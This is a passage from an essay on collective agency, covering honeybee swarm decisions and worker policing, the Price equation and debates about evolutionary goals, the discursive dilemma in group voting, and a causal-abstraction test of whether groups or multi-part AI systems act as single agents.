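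The fifth swarm's scouts also found the large box, but they hardly danced for it, and nobody knows why. The study had only five trials, and the researchers judged the boxes by what bees prefer, without checking whether colonies survive better in larger ones. That would be a serious gap in a study of adaptation, but it matters less here because an agent's choices should be judged by its own preferences.

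Scouts danced much longer for the better box. In two swarms that Seeley and Buhrman filmed, a dance for a 40-litre box contained 35 to 38 waggle runs on average, and a dance for a 15-litre box contained 13 or 14. The difference grows because each scout shortens her dance by about 15 circuits every time she returns from the site. A scout who starts with 90 circuits will perform 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one who starts with 30 will perform 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. Recruits inspect a site themselves before they dance for it, which keeps one bee's mistake from spreading.

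A scout judges the cavity she has seen, and the number of scouts then grows fastest at the best site, so no bee has to compare all the sites. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees never visit a site, and most of the others visit only one.

Seeley and his colleagues tested whether scouts respond to a quorum, meaning a sufficient number of bees at one site. They had first suspected that the scouts waited until all the dancers agreed, but some swarms took off while the dancers were still divided. Swarms regularly began preparing to fly once 15 or more scouts were visible at a box together. When the researchers spread the scouts out by placing five identical boxes side by side, four swarms took off after an average of 442 minutes, compared with 196 minutes with a single box.

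Once there is a quorum, scouts return to the cluster and press against other bees while making a high-pitched sound, which prompts those bees to warm their flight muscles. The warm-up usually takes at least an hour, and the remaining disagreement normally disappears by then. If it doesn't, the swarm takes off but cannot fly away together, and has to settle again.

### Scouts and neurons

Scouts can also stop each other from dancing. A bee sends a stop signal by butting a dancer with her head and vibrating for a fraction of a second. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but several make the dancer likely to stop. Seeley and colleagues (2011) gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked the scouts from each box with a different colour of paint. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their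 own. After the choice, they received 185 from scouts of the other box and 210 from their own, so the signals no longer targeted rivals and instead ended the dancing altogether.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of this process. For two sites, A and B, it can be written as

$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = \gamma_A x_U + \rho_A x_U x_A - \alpha_A x_A - \beta x_A x_B$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the proportions of scouts committed to each site, and $x_U$ is the proportion committed to neither. The four terms represent scouts discovering site A themselves, dancers recruiting scouts to it, scouts losing interest, and supporters of B stopping scouts committed to A. A matching equation describes B. Seeley and colleagues found that in this model, the swarm settles into a permanent tie if the two sites are equally good and stop signals are rare. Above a critical rate of stop signalling,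 the tie becomes unstable. Whichever site is ahead then has more scouts to stop its rival's dancers, so its lead grows until the swarm chooses it.

Many models of choice in primate brains have the same structure. Separate populations of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for different options and inhibit each other until one reaches a threshold. Their activity also decays, as in Schurger's model of the readiness potential, and the scouts' shrinking dances have a similar effect. The likeness helps explain how units with very little information can make a good choice together. But the likeness alone isn't evidence of agency, because similar equations describe two species of weed competing for a field. The evidence that the swarm is an agent comes from how it responds when researchers change its options.

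### Workers that eat each other's eggs

All the scouts benefit if the swarm finds a good home, so they have little reason for conflict when house-hunting. Workers have more reason for conflict over reproduction. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so workers can have sons even though they cannot mate. The beekeeping blog The Apiarist reports Visscher's findings that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, but that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

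Kin selection theory, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed in 1964, suggests a reason. A gene can spread by helping relatives who carry copies of it. One common measure of relatedness is the chance that a gene picked at random from one individual is also present in another because both inherited it from the same ancestor. A male bee has only one set of genes and passes all of it to each daughter, so workers with the same father share all the genes they got from him. Workers with different fathers are related only through the queen. If a queen mates with *n* males and uses their sperm equally, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

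| Males the queen mated with | Worker's own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker would pass on more copies of her genes through the queen's sons than through other workers' sons. She would pass on the most through her own. If every worker favors sons in that order and removes other workers' eggs, hardly any worker's son survives.

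Ratnieks and Visscher tested this idea in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They used forceps to move queen-laid and worker-laid eggs into neighbouring cells of a comb, then put the comb into another colony, in a part of the hive that its queen could not enter. In his lecture slides *Male Production*, Ratnieks reports that all 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs, and that many of those eggs disappeared within an hour. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that across experiments of this kind, about 2% of worker-laid eggs survived, compared with about 50% of queen-laid eggs.

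Moving the eggs seems to have caused much of the 50% loss of queen-laid eggs, a rate that would make policing very wasteful. When the 2014 researchers left queen-laid eggs in place, workers removed only 9.6% of those in male cells over two days, and queens soon replaced most of them. These figures fit Visscher's. If workers lay 7 of every 100 male eggs and 2% of those survive, while 90% of the queen's 93 survive, workers' sons should make up about 0.17% of males, close to the one in a thousand he found.

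Relatedness also predicts which other insects police. In a comparison of ants, bees and wasps that Ratnieks summarises, workers policed in all 7 species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and in only 7 of the 34 where they were not. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes another possible explanation for those last 7 species, which is that worker reproduction harms the colony, so preventing it makes the colony more efficient. Neither explanation easily fits the ant *Camponotus floridanus*. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that its workers police only in large colonies, though relatedness stays the same as a colony grows and worker reproduction should be most harmful when it is small. Workers in small colonies seem not to lay eggs, so there may be nothing for them to police.

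### Selection within groups and between groups

A worker who laid many eggs and got away with it would leave more descendants than her sisters, but a colony full of such workers might do badly against other colonies. In the 1970s, George Price, an American chemist who had taken up genetics in London, published an equation that separates these two effects. For a population divided into groups of equal size, it is

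$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(W_k, Z_k) + \operatorname{E}(W_k\,\Delta Z_k)$$

Suppose that the trait in question is cooperation. The terms then have these meanings:

- $\bar{z}$ is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is its change over one generation;
- $\bar{w}$ is the average number of offspring per individual;
- $Z_k$ is the share of cooperators in group *k*, and $\Delta Z_k$ is the change in that share;
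- $W_k$ is the average number of offspring per member of group *k*;
- Cov, the covariance, is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member;
- E is the average over all groups.

The covariance measures selection between groups. If offspring resemble their parents, the other term measures selection within them.

In a simple example, two groups have ten members each. Each member has one offspring, plus five times the share of cooperators in its group, but cooperators have one fewer because they help others. Offspring are the same type as their parents and replace them.

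| | Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per non-cooperator | Share of cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 32 of 42, or 76% |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18, or 11% |
| Both | 10 of 20 | | | 34 of 60, or 57% |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% in one and from 20% to 11% in the other, but rises from 50% to 57% in the whole population. The more cooperative group has 4.2 offspring per member and the other has 1.8, which gives a covariance of 0.36 between a group's share of cooperators and its offspring per member. Adding the within-group term of −0.16 gives 0.20, and dividing that by the average of 3 offspring gives a rise of 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

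The rise would not last if the groups stayed separate, because cooperators would keep losing within each group until hardly any remained. For cooperation to persist, the groups have to break up and form again in a way that brings cooperators together.

Kin selection gives the same result by a different calculation. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost. A cooperator adds half an offspring to each of ten members, so *b* is 5, and *c* is 1. Here *r* is the fraction of the total variation in cooperation that lies between groups, which is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. So *rb* is 1.8, which is greater than *c*, and cooperation spreads. Many biologists therefore regard kin selection and group selection as two ways of calculating the same change.

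The equation doesn't show what caused the change. If some deer are faster than others and each runs only to save itself, a herd with more fast deer will lose fewer to wolves, and the covariance between herds will be positive even though no deer affects another. Biologists distinguish such a herd of fast deer from a fast herd, whose members do something together that helps the herd escape.

### When a group becomes an individual

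The same 20 individuals can be divided in other ways, and the division determines which kind of selection is stronger.

| Cooperators in the two groups | Between-group term | Within-group term | Share of cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 42% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 57% |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 83% |

When all the members of a group are alike, selection cannot favour one member over another, so it acts only on differences between groups. A body comes close to this because its cells descend from one fertilised egg, but mutations can restore selection among cells, as they do in cancer.

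A honeybee colony is far from genetically uniform. When the workers have ten different fathers between them, their average relatedness is only 0.3. Policing reduces within-group selection even though the workers still differ genetically, because almost none of those differences affect who has sons. A queen who mates with many males makes her daughters less closely related, but she may also make the colony more unified, because her daughters then benefit from policing each other.

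John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called it a "major transition" when units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, bacteria became the mitochondria of complex cells, cells joined into bodies, and some insects formed colonies. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* points out that explaining a body's parts by their contribution to its reproduction assumes such a transition has already happened, because there was once no body to reproduce.

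In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), the biologist Andy Gardner argues that a group counts as an agent with the goal of maximising its fitness only if selection within it is absent or negligible. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha similarly requires an evolved agent's traits to have "unity of purpose", meaning that they evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* don't meet this condition, because far more of their female larvae develop into queens than a colony can use, and workers kill most of these queens.

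Honeybee colonies are much more unified, but not perfectly so, since some workers still lay eggs. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that people can also be quite disunified and still be agents. The drinker who wants one thing on Monday and another on Friday is an example. If unity is a matter of degree, we can say without an exact cut-off that a honeybee colony has more of it than a *Melipona* colony and probably less than a body.

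### Genes, organisms and "Mother Nature"

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that selection ultimately benefits genes, because bodies and colonies die but copies of a gene can last for millions of years. On this gene's-eye view, biologists can often explain a trait by asking how it would help a gene to spread, as in the reasoning about workers' eggs. This view is most useful when a gene spreads at the organism's expense, as with male sterility in plants, which isn't plausibly a goal of the plant. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through seeds and not through pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from producing pollen can spread if the plant then produces a few more seeds.

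That does not make the gene an agent in the sense used here. A gene cannot register its situation and try another route, and Dawkins meant the selfishness as a metaphor. According to Wilson, Okasha accepts that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, and justifies talk of their goals only by the adaptations they produce. Wilson doubts that even the favourite examples require such talk. Fire ant workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. The whole ant does the smelling and killing, though one can describe this as the gene eliminating its rival.

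Gardner also disagrees with Dawkins about what a gene is. Dawkins treats it as a type with copies in many bodies, whereas Gardner treats it as a particular piece of DNA. Only a particular piece can have come from an individual's mother or father, and biologists who study conflicts between maternal and paternal genes need that distinction. In Gardner's view, a gene may also help copies of itself elsewhere, so genes aren't always selfish.

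Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, attributes the goals to organisms. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he compares an evolved organism to an agent that chooses, from the traits available to it, those that maximise its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts the organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Grafen tried to show mathematically when selection leads to the traits that such an agent would choose.

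Okasha replies that no theorem shows that selection maximises fitness in general, because every such result depends on assumptions that sometimes fail. Sickle-cell disease is a standard example of such a failure. Where malaria is common, people with one sickle-cell gene and one normal gene survive best, but on average half the children of two such parents have some other combination. Selection therefore can't give everybody the best combination. Okasha concludes that biologists have to show case by case that a trait is well adapted.

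Gardner thinks this misses how biologists use the idea. They treat an organism as an agent to derive predictions, much as they allow fractional rabbits in models of rabbit populations, and they don't have to believe that any trait has reached its optimum. This is a good defence of Grafen's analogy as a tool, but it doesn't establish that the organism has goals of its own. Whether it does depends on how it responds to disturbances.

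Okasha's most useful distinction is between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating selection itself as one. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes that popular culture often does the second, describing "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Darwin named natural selection by analogy with the work of breeders, who are agents. A breeder can keep a disappointing dog because its puppies may be valuable, but selection has no foresight and can't favor a harmful trait for the sake of a later benefit. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs all the way down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up. A shorter route would be better, but giraffes inherited the nerve from fish-like ancestors, in which the route was direct, and their anatomy evolved through small changes that each had to be workable.

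Selection also need not maximise anything that would count as its goal. Suppose the 20 individuals from the earlier example live as one group. Cooperators always have one offspring fewer than the others, so their share falls from 50% to 42% in a generation and they eventually disappear. As they do, the average number of offspring falls from 3 to 1. A Mother Nature who cared about the population would have prevented this. Grafen's analogy correctly predicts the outcome, because each individual does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

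Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" covers only the direct effect of selection on average fitness, with individuals' surroundings, including their neighbours, held constant. It therefore doesn't show that selection always raises average fitness. In the first generation of the example, the direct effect is a gain of 0.08 offspring per individual, because fewer individuals give up offspring to help others, but the loss of that help lowers the average by 0.42. Gardner reads the theorem as identifying the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal, without predicting that anything reaches an optimum. On this reading, too, selection is the process that produced the agent.

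### The colony and the four tests

The colony here is the queen, the workers and their young, considered over a few days for a swarm and over years for an established hive. Seeley and Buhrman ran something close to the goal test while preparing their main experiment. After three swarms had come to prefer a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one, the researchers made the large box a worse site by widening its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres. The scouts abandoned it, and all three swarms took off toward the small box, one of them within an hour. A swarm differs from the crowd in the shopping mall because most of its bees never look for a site.

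The colony passes the prediction test for where a swarm will go. Someone who knew only the size of the boxes and assumed that the swarm wanted the best one would have been right in four of the five trials, while someone who picked the first box that scouts visited would have done much worse. Counting scouts and stop signals is a better way to predict when the swarm will leave, or whether two equally good sites will cause a delay.

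The colony does best on the whole-over-parts test. Hundreds of scouts search in different directions at once, and together they select the best of a dozen sites even though most scouts have seen only one.

A colony also has standards of its own, which do not depend on a beekeeper's judgment. It replaces its workers, and its queen if she dies, and it may not survive the winter if it moves into a poor cavity. But its members can go back to acting on their own standards. If a colony loses its queen and fails to raise another, many workers begin to lay eggs, and the colony produces a last generation of males before it dies out.

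### Natural selection and the four tests

We could test whether selection has goals by adding an antibiotic to flasks of bacteria and watching for many generations. One population may become resistant by pumping the drug out, another by making an enzyme that destroys it. Resistance is an end only for the bacteria, not for selection, even though the populations reach it by different routes. If the drug is removed and resistance makes the bacteria reproduce less, selection will usually favour those without it. Selection can also spread a trait that drives the population to extinction, as it nearly did with the non-cooperators. Selection fails the goal test because there is no outcome that it restores when something blocks that outcome.

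The claim that nature wants the species to flourish also fails the prediction test, because it makes the wrong prediction about the non-cooperators. The Price equation and Hamilton's rule predict the outcome correctly without referring to what nature wants.

The whole-over-parts test is harder to decide. A population evolving over millions of years produced the waggle dance, which no individual bee invented. Watson and Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can do something like learning, because past selection shapes how embryos develop, which makes some new variations more likely than others. If they are right, an evolving lineage may find useful forms better than blind trial and error. But what the lineage has learned is stored in its organisms and their genes, so this argument supports attributing competence to lineages, not to selection.

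Natural selection has no standards of its own to meet. Whether a trait succeeds depends on the organisms and their surroundings, and selection does nothing to keep itself going. If every bacterium in a flask dies, selection there stops, but this is a failure only for the bacteria.

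## A committee that votes on connected questions

A committee often has to answer several questions that bear on one another, whereas a swarm of bees choosing a tree has only one to settle. If the committee finds that a machine is dangerous and that a cheap guard would make it safe, it has a reason to buy the guard, and people can fairly complain if it refuses. A committee can therefore contradict itself, and an agent that does so too often cannot act on its own judgments.

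### Markets, rescues and corporations

Pettit distinguishes three ways in which people combine. Buyers and sellers in a market together produce an effect, such as a higher price for wheat, that none of them need aim at. Bathers who link arms to reach a drowning child all aim at the rescue, but the chain breaks up once the child is safe. A corporation keeps forming judgments and goals, and acts on them as circumstances change. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit counts corporations, but not unincorporated groups, as agents in a straightforward sense.

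List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* draws a similar distinction among the beliefs and desires that people ascribe to groups. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what individuals think. On the Iowa Presidential Election Market, for example, people trade bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins. If a bet costs 60 cents, we can say that "the market" gives the candidate a 60% chance, even if no trader believes exactly that.

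Members of a group have a common attitude if they all hold it, all believe that the others hold it, all believe that the others believe this, and so on. Paper money keeps its value through common beliefs. People can be wrong about what others think. One survey suggested that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what the group does, even if most members don't share it or know about it. For example, a state may act on intelligence reports that most of its citizens have never heard of.

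### What acting together involves

Two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and know this about each other, do not yet intend to go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) uses this case to introduce a puzzle. A joint intention seems to be more than a sum of individual ones, yet each person can intend only with his or her own mind.

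The philosopher John Searle imagines people in a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A dance company could perform exactly the same movements, but only the dancers would be acting together. For Searle, each dancer has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", which cannot be broken down into ordinary intentions. Searle supports this with the case of business graduates who have read Adam Smith and believe that they help humanity by pursuing their own profit. Each intends to do their part in helping humanity, but the graduates are not cooperating. Since a we-intention exists in one person's head, someone could have the intention "we are pushing this car" even if nobody else is pushing.

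Bratman tries to explain joint action in terms of ordinary plans. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it and that their detailed plans fit together. If one plans to paint it green and the other purple, and neither will adjust, they have no shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes David Velleman's objection that people can intend only what is up to them. Whether two people paint a house is not up to either one. Bratman replies that a person can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if sunshine is predictable, and can likewise intend that the two of them paint the house if the partner's cooperation is predictable.

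Margaret Gilbert begins with what the participants owe each other. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for her, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which both enter by showing that they are ready and which neither can cancel alone. Bratman thinks such obligations usually accompany joint action but are not essential to it. Two raiders can pillage a village together, though neither can have a moral duty to do his share. Gilbert answers that the raiders' obligation to each other is real but not moral.

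Any of these accounts could explain the bathers' rescue. Only Gilbert's adds a collective subject, and List doubts that we need a new subject every time two people take a walk. The members of a group agent also do not have to act together in any of these senses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the United States funds a graduate student's rocket research in order to win the space race. The student contributes to the country's goal but may care only about a career and a mortgage. However, a group agent does need judgments consistent enough to act on, and voting does not reliably produce them.

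### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant breached it (*q*), and not otherwise. The three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? (*p*) | Breach? (*q*) | Liable? (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
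| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins. If they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

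Such contradictions aren't especially rare. If three judges answered both premises by tossing coins, the majority would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%. As the panel grew, the figure would approach 25%. Real judges hear the same evidence and tend to agree more often than they would by chance, so the true rate is probably lower.

### Why no voting rule escapes

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem, so long as the rule meets three conditions:

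- universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views that members might hold, provided each member is rational;
- anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of views;
- systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, so if exactly the same people support two propositions, the group gives both the same answer.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if the group accepts either the proposition or its negation for every proposition under consideration. They are deductively closed if the group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from those it already accepts.

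The example of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court's answer to a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. Two judges support *p*, two support *q*, and two support "not both", so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", since it has rejected the negation. It must then accept *p*, which it has rejected.

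The same argument applies to larger panels with an odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, and the three propositions still have equal support. In an even-numbered group, half the members may accept both premises while the other half reject both. The conjunction "*p* and *q*" and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both the conjunction and its negation, or neither.

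A group can escape only by giving something up:

| Condition given up | What the group does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Discusses until members' views are better aligned | They may never become so |
| Anonymity | Lets one member or a small board decide | Members no longer have an equal say |
| Systematicity | Votes on premises and derives the rest | It may overrule a majority on the conclusion |
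| Completeness | Accepts only what a large majority supports | Some questions stay open |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Keeps the majority's answers as they are | Its judgments are a poor guide to action |

Discussion can make a majority's answers consistent without producing agreement. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end and all those who say no are at the other. The majority's answers will then always match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. The three judges can't stand in such a line. Judge 2 would have to be at one end because of the first question, and Judge 1 at the other because of the second. Judge 3, the only one who says yes to liability, would then be in the middle, between two who say no.

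Requiring a large enough majority prevents contradictions. With three questions, more than two-thirds of the members must agree on an answer. The court would then decide nothing, because no answer has more than two votes out of three. Even when the rule gives answers, they may be incomplete. In a group of ten, suppose that four members accept both premises, three accept only *p* and three accept only *q*. Each premise passes with seven votes, but "*p* and *q*" gets only four and does not pass. If the group infers "*p* and *q*" from the premises anyway, it accepts something that six of its members reject.

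Voting on the premises is often the most practical way to avoid inconsistent group judgments, but members have to agree on which propositions are the premises. One member may be more certain that the defendant is not liable than of anything about the contract, and so reason backwards from the verdict.

### A decision that every member opposes

In another of List and Pettit's examples, employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will approve this only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

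| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the premises, it will approve a sacrifice that every employee opposes. List and Pettit infer that a group agent's view on a question can't always depend only on its members' views on that question. In List's account, the group's view depends on the members' views across a set of connected questions and on their other contributions.

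The reasoning is valid for a group that has to answer every question consistently. In the court case there are four consistent sets of answers, and each contradicts a majority of the judges on at least one question. Voting on liability alone doesn't avoid the conflict. If the court finds the defendant not liable and still holds that the contract was valid, it must deny the breach that two judges affirmed. But a group doesn't have to overrule a majority if it can leave questions open, or if its majority views happen to be consistent.

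A difference between a group's view and its members' views does not show that the group has a mind. A pollster could question three strangers, apply the premise rule to their answers and report a conclusion that all three reject. No agent would hold that conclusion, because nobody would be acting on it. A group can also be an agent without such a difference, as a board whose members always agreed could be.

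How the group treats its earlier judgments is better evidence of agency. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Different majorities might support the two promises and oppose the cuts, leaving the party with a budget that doesn't add up. A party that notices this and revises one of its commitments is behaving much more like an agent than one that just counts votes again.

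The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to inferring a group mind even here, because each member's intention to keep the group consistent may explain everything. That is probably true of the employees, but their intentions explain how the company manages to be an agent, much as neurons explain how Maria managed to choose a charity. If different employees had doubted the danger, the guard and the cost, but the majorities had stayed the same, the company would still have approved the sacrifice, because its decision depended on its own judgments on the three premises.

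The objection suggests a useful test of what members do when they dislike the result. If they follow the rule anyway, the company's judgment helps explain their behavior. If they abandon the rule whenever its result is unwelcome, their own preferences explain the outcome better.

### Borrowed voices and divided persons

Thomas Hobbes gave a simpler account of group agency in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that a crowd becomes one person when its members authorise a representative to speak and act for them, as a client authorises a lawyer. If the representative is a monarch, the group can be as consistent as the monarch is, but this violates anonymity, the requirement that all members' judgments count equally. Hobbes also allowed the representative to be an assembly, whose majority speaks for everyone. The discursive dilemma shows that majority decisions on connected questions can contradict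 each other, so an assembly needs more than majority rule to speak as one person.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton, an individualist, regarded talk of group minds as metaphor. In his example, "the working class is determined to resist a law" means that all or most workers are. This is right about aggregate attitudes but wrong about the employees' company, which approved what all its members opposed. An individualist can instead make the better claim that the company's view is nothing more than the employees' views combined by a rule they follow. List largely agrees about what the view consists of, so the remaining dispute is about explanation. With three employees, anyone can replace "the company decided" with a list of votes. In a firm of fifty thousand people, most of whom never considered the question, the list would be far longer and would hide the pattern an observer needs.

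Another puzzle is how a group could adopt a consistency rule before it is an agent that can adopt anything. It seems that founders, members or legislators can set up the rule for the group, which can later revise it by its own procedures.

Carol Rovane accepts group agents but thinks List and Pettit are too conservative in treating human beings as natural persons. In her view, nobody is a unified rational agent by nature. Unity takes effort, and people can achieve it within a group, a whole human life or part of one. An employee who privately opposes the sacrifice may spend the morning working out how the company can pay for the guard. Rovane would say that some of that employee's thoughts belong to the company's point of view and others to one that covers only part of a human being. This description fits people who keep their roles strictly apart. But most employees can compare the two points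 of view and resign if the conflict becomes too great, which suggests that one agent is still weighing both.

Many defenders of group agency treat a group as a black box, just as Dennett's intentional stance ignores what happens in a person's brain. They ascribe beliefs and desires to the group if these explain its outward behaviour. Fabian Corver argues in *Explaining collective agency* (2025) that this is a mistake, and that the primary evidence should be what the members involved in a decision believe and intend.

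Two courts might both find a defendant not liable, one because most of its judges think the contract was invalid, and the other because most think the defendant kept to it. The verdicts are the same, but the courts will disagree when somebody else sues over the same contract. Corver is right that an observer has to look inside the courts to learn this quickly. However, members' opinions can mislead an observer who doesn't know the rule that combines them. Somebody who asked the three employees about the pay rise would get three refusals and predict the wrong decision.

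### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also treat the group as a black box, but they require more than a plausible description of it as an agent. They were concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. They define a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one agent in place of many, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions.

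The test compares two routes to a prediction. An investigator can change something in the detailed model, let all the individuals respond, and translate the result into the simple model's terms. The investigator can also translate the change first and then let the single agent respond. If both routes give the same result for every change the investigator can translate, the simple model is a "causal abstraction" of the detailed one.

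A common type of learning program, called actor-critic, passes this test. It has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Suppose one action earns a reward 30% of the time and another 50%. The critic learns these rates and the actor picks the second action. If somebody then swaps the rates, the critic's ratings change and the actor switches to the first. The critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at high ratings, but together they make the same choices as a single agent that wants reward.

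Sharing a goal is not enough for a group to count as one agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two players who only respond to each other can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The four cells that stayed at 1100 in the example of Watson's measure were stuck in the same way. If each player instead assumed the other would adapt, both would choose 1, and they would count as one agent.

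The definition needs to rule out goals that fit any behaviour, such as the reward of zero everywhere that Abel and colleagues discuss. Ascribing such a goal to a group never leads to a false prediction, because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy (its rule for responding to what it observes) changes in at least some circumstances. A thermostat does not qualify, because it closes its switch below 20 degrees whether it is wired to a heater or a cooler.

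They also prove that a whole can be a non-trivial agent only if at least one of the parts behind its decision would change its policy in some circumstances. A committee whose members vote by fixed rules, whatever the consequences, therefore does not become a non-trivial agent by adding up their votes. The proof assumes that the simple model preserves all the information the decision depends on, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one.

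### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To see how voting rules affect collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total:

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

Here *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. The simple model forgets the citizens and gives each country a single utility of the same form, with its own *A*, *B* and *D*. A country that does the best it can, given what the others do, will choose

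$$q = \frac{A}{2B} - \frac{D}{B}\,Q$$

Suppose there are just two countries, each with *A* = 40, *B* = 10 and *D* = 1. Each pollutes 1.67 units. If a campaign lowers *A* to 36 in one, that country cuts its pollution to 1.48, and the other raises its own to 1.68 because the total has fallen. The simple model has to predict such responses correctly.

The researchers lowered the citizens' *a* values by random amounts, as taxes or advocacy might, and calculated how each country would then vote. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these cases to learn how changes among citizens affect the countries' preferences. They then tested it on 500 new cases against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

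| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments remove the incentive to lie, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The 95.0% therefore measures how well the network learned and is not a discovery about countries.

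Under median voting, a country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. The simple model was not guaranteed to work here, so the 88.6% is more informative. But it is not very surprising, because the country does what its median voter wants, and that voter's utility has the form the model assumes.

Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of learning a translation for this rule. The country still pursues the dictator's goal perfectly after each draw, but the model can't predict whose goal that will be. The country resembles a series of agents more than a single lasting one.

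The baseline is also weak because it leaves out the change it is supposed to predict. The prediction test requires a comparison with the best alternative, such as a network that predicts pollution directly without assuming that countries want anything. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. The simulated citizens also vote on a single number, so the discursive dilemma never arises.

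### The four tests

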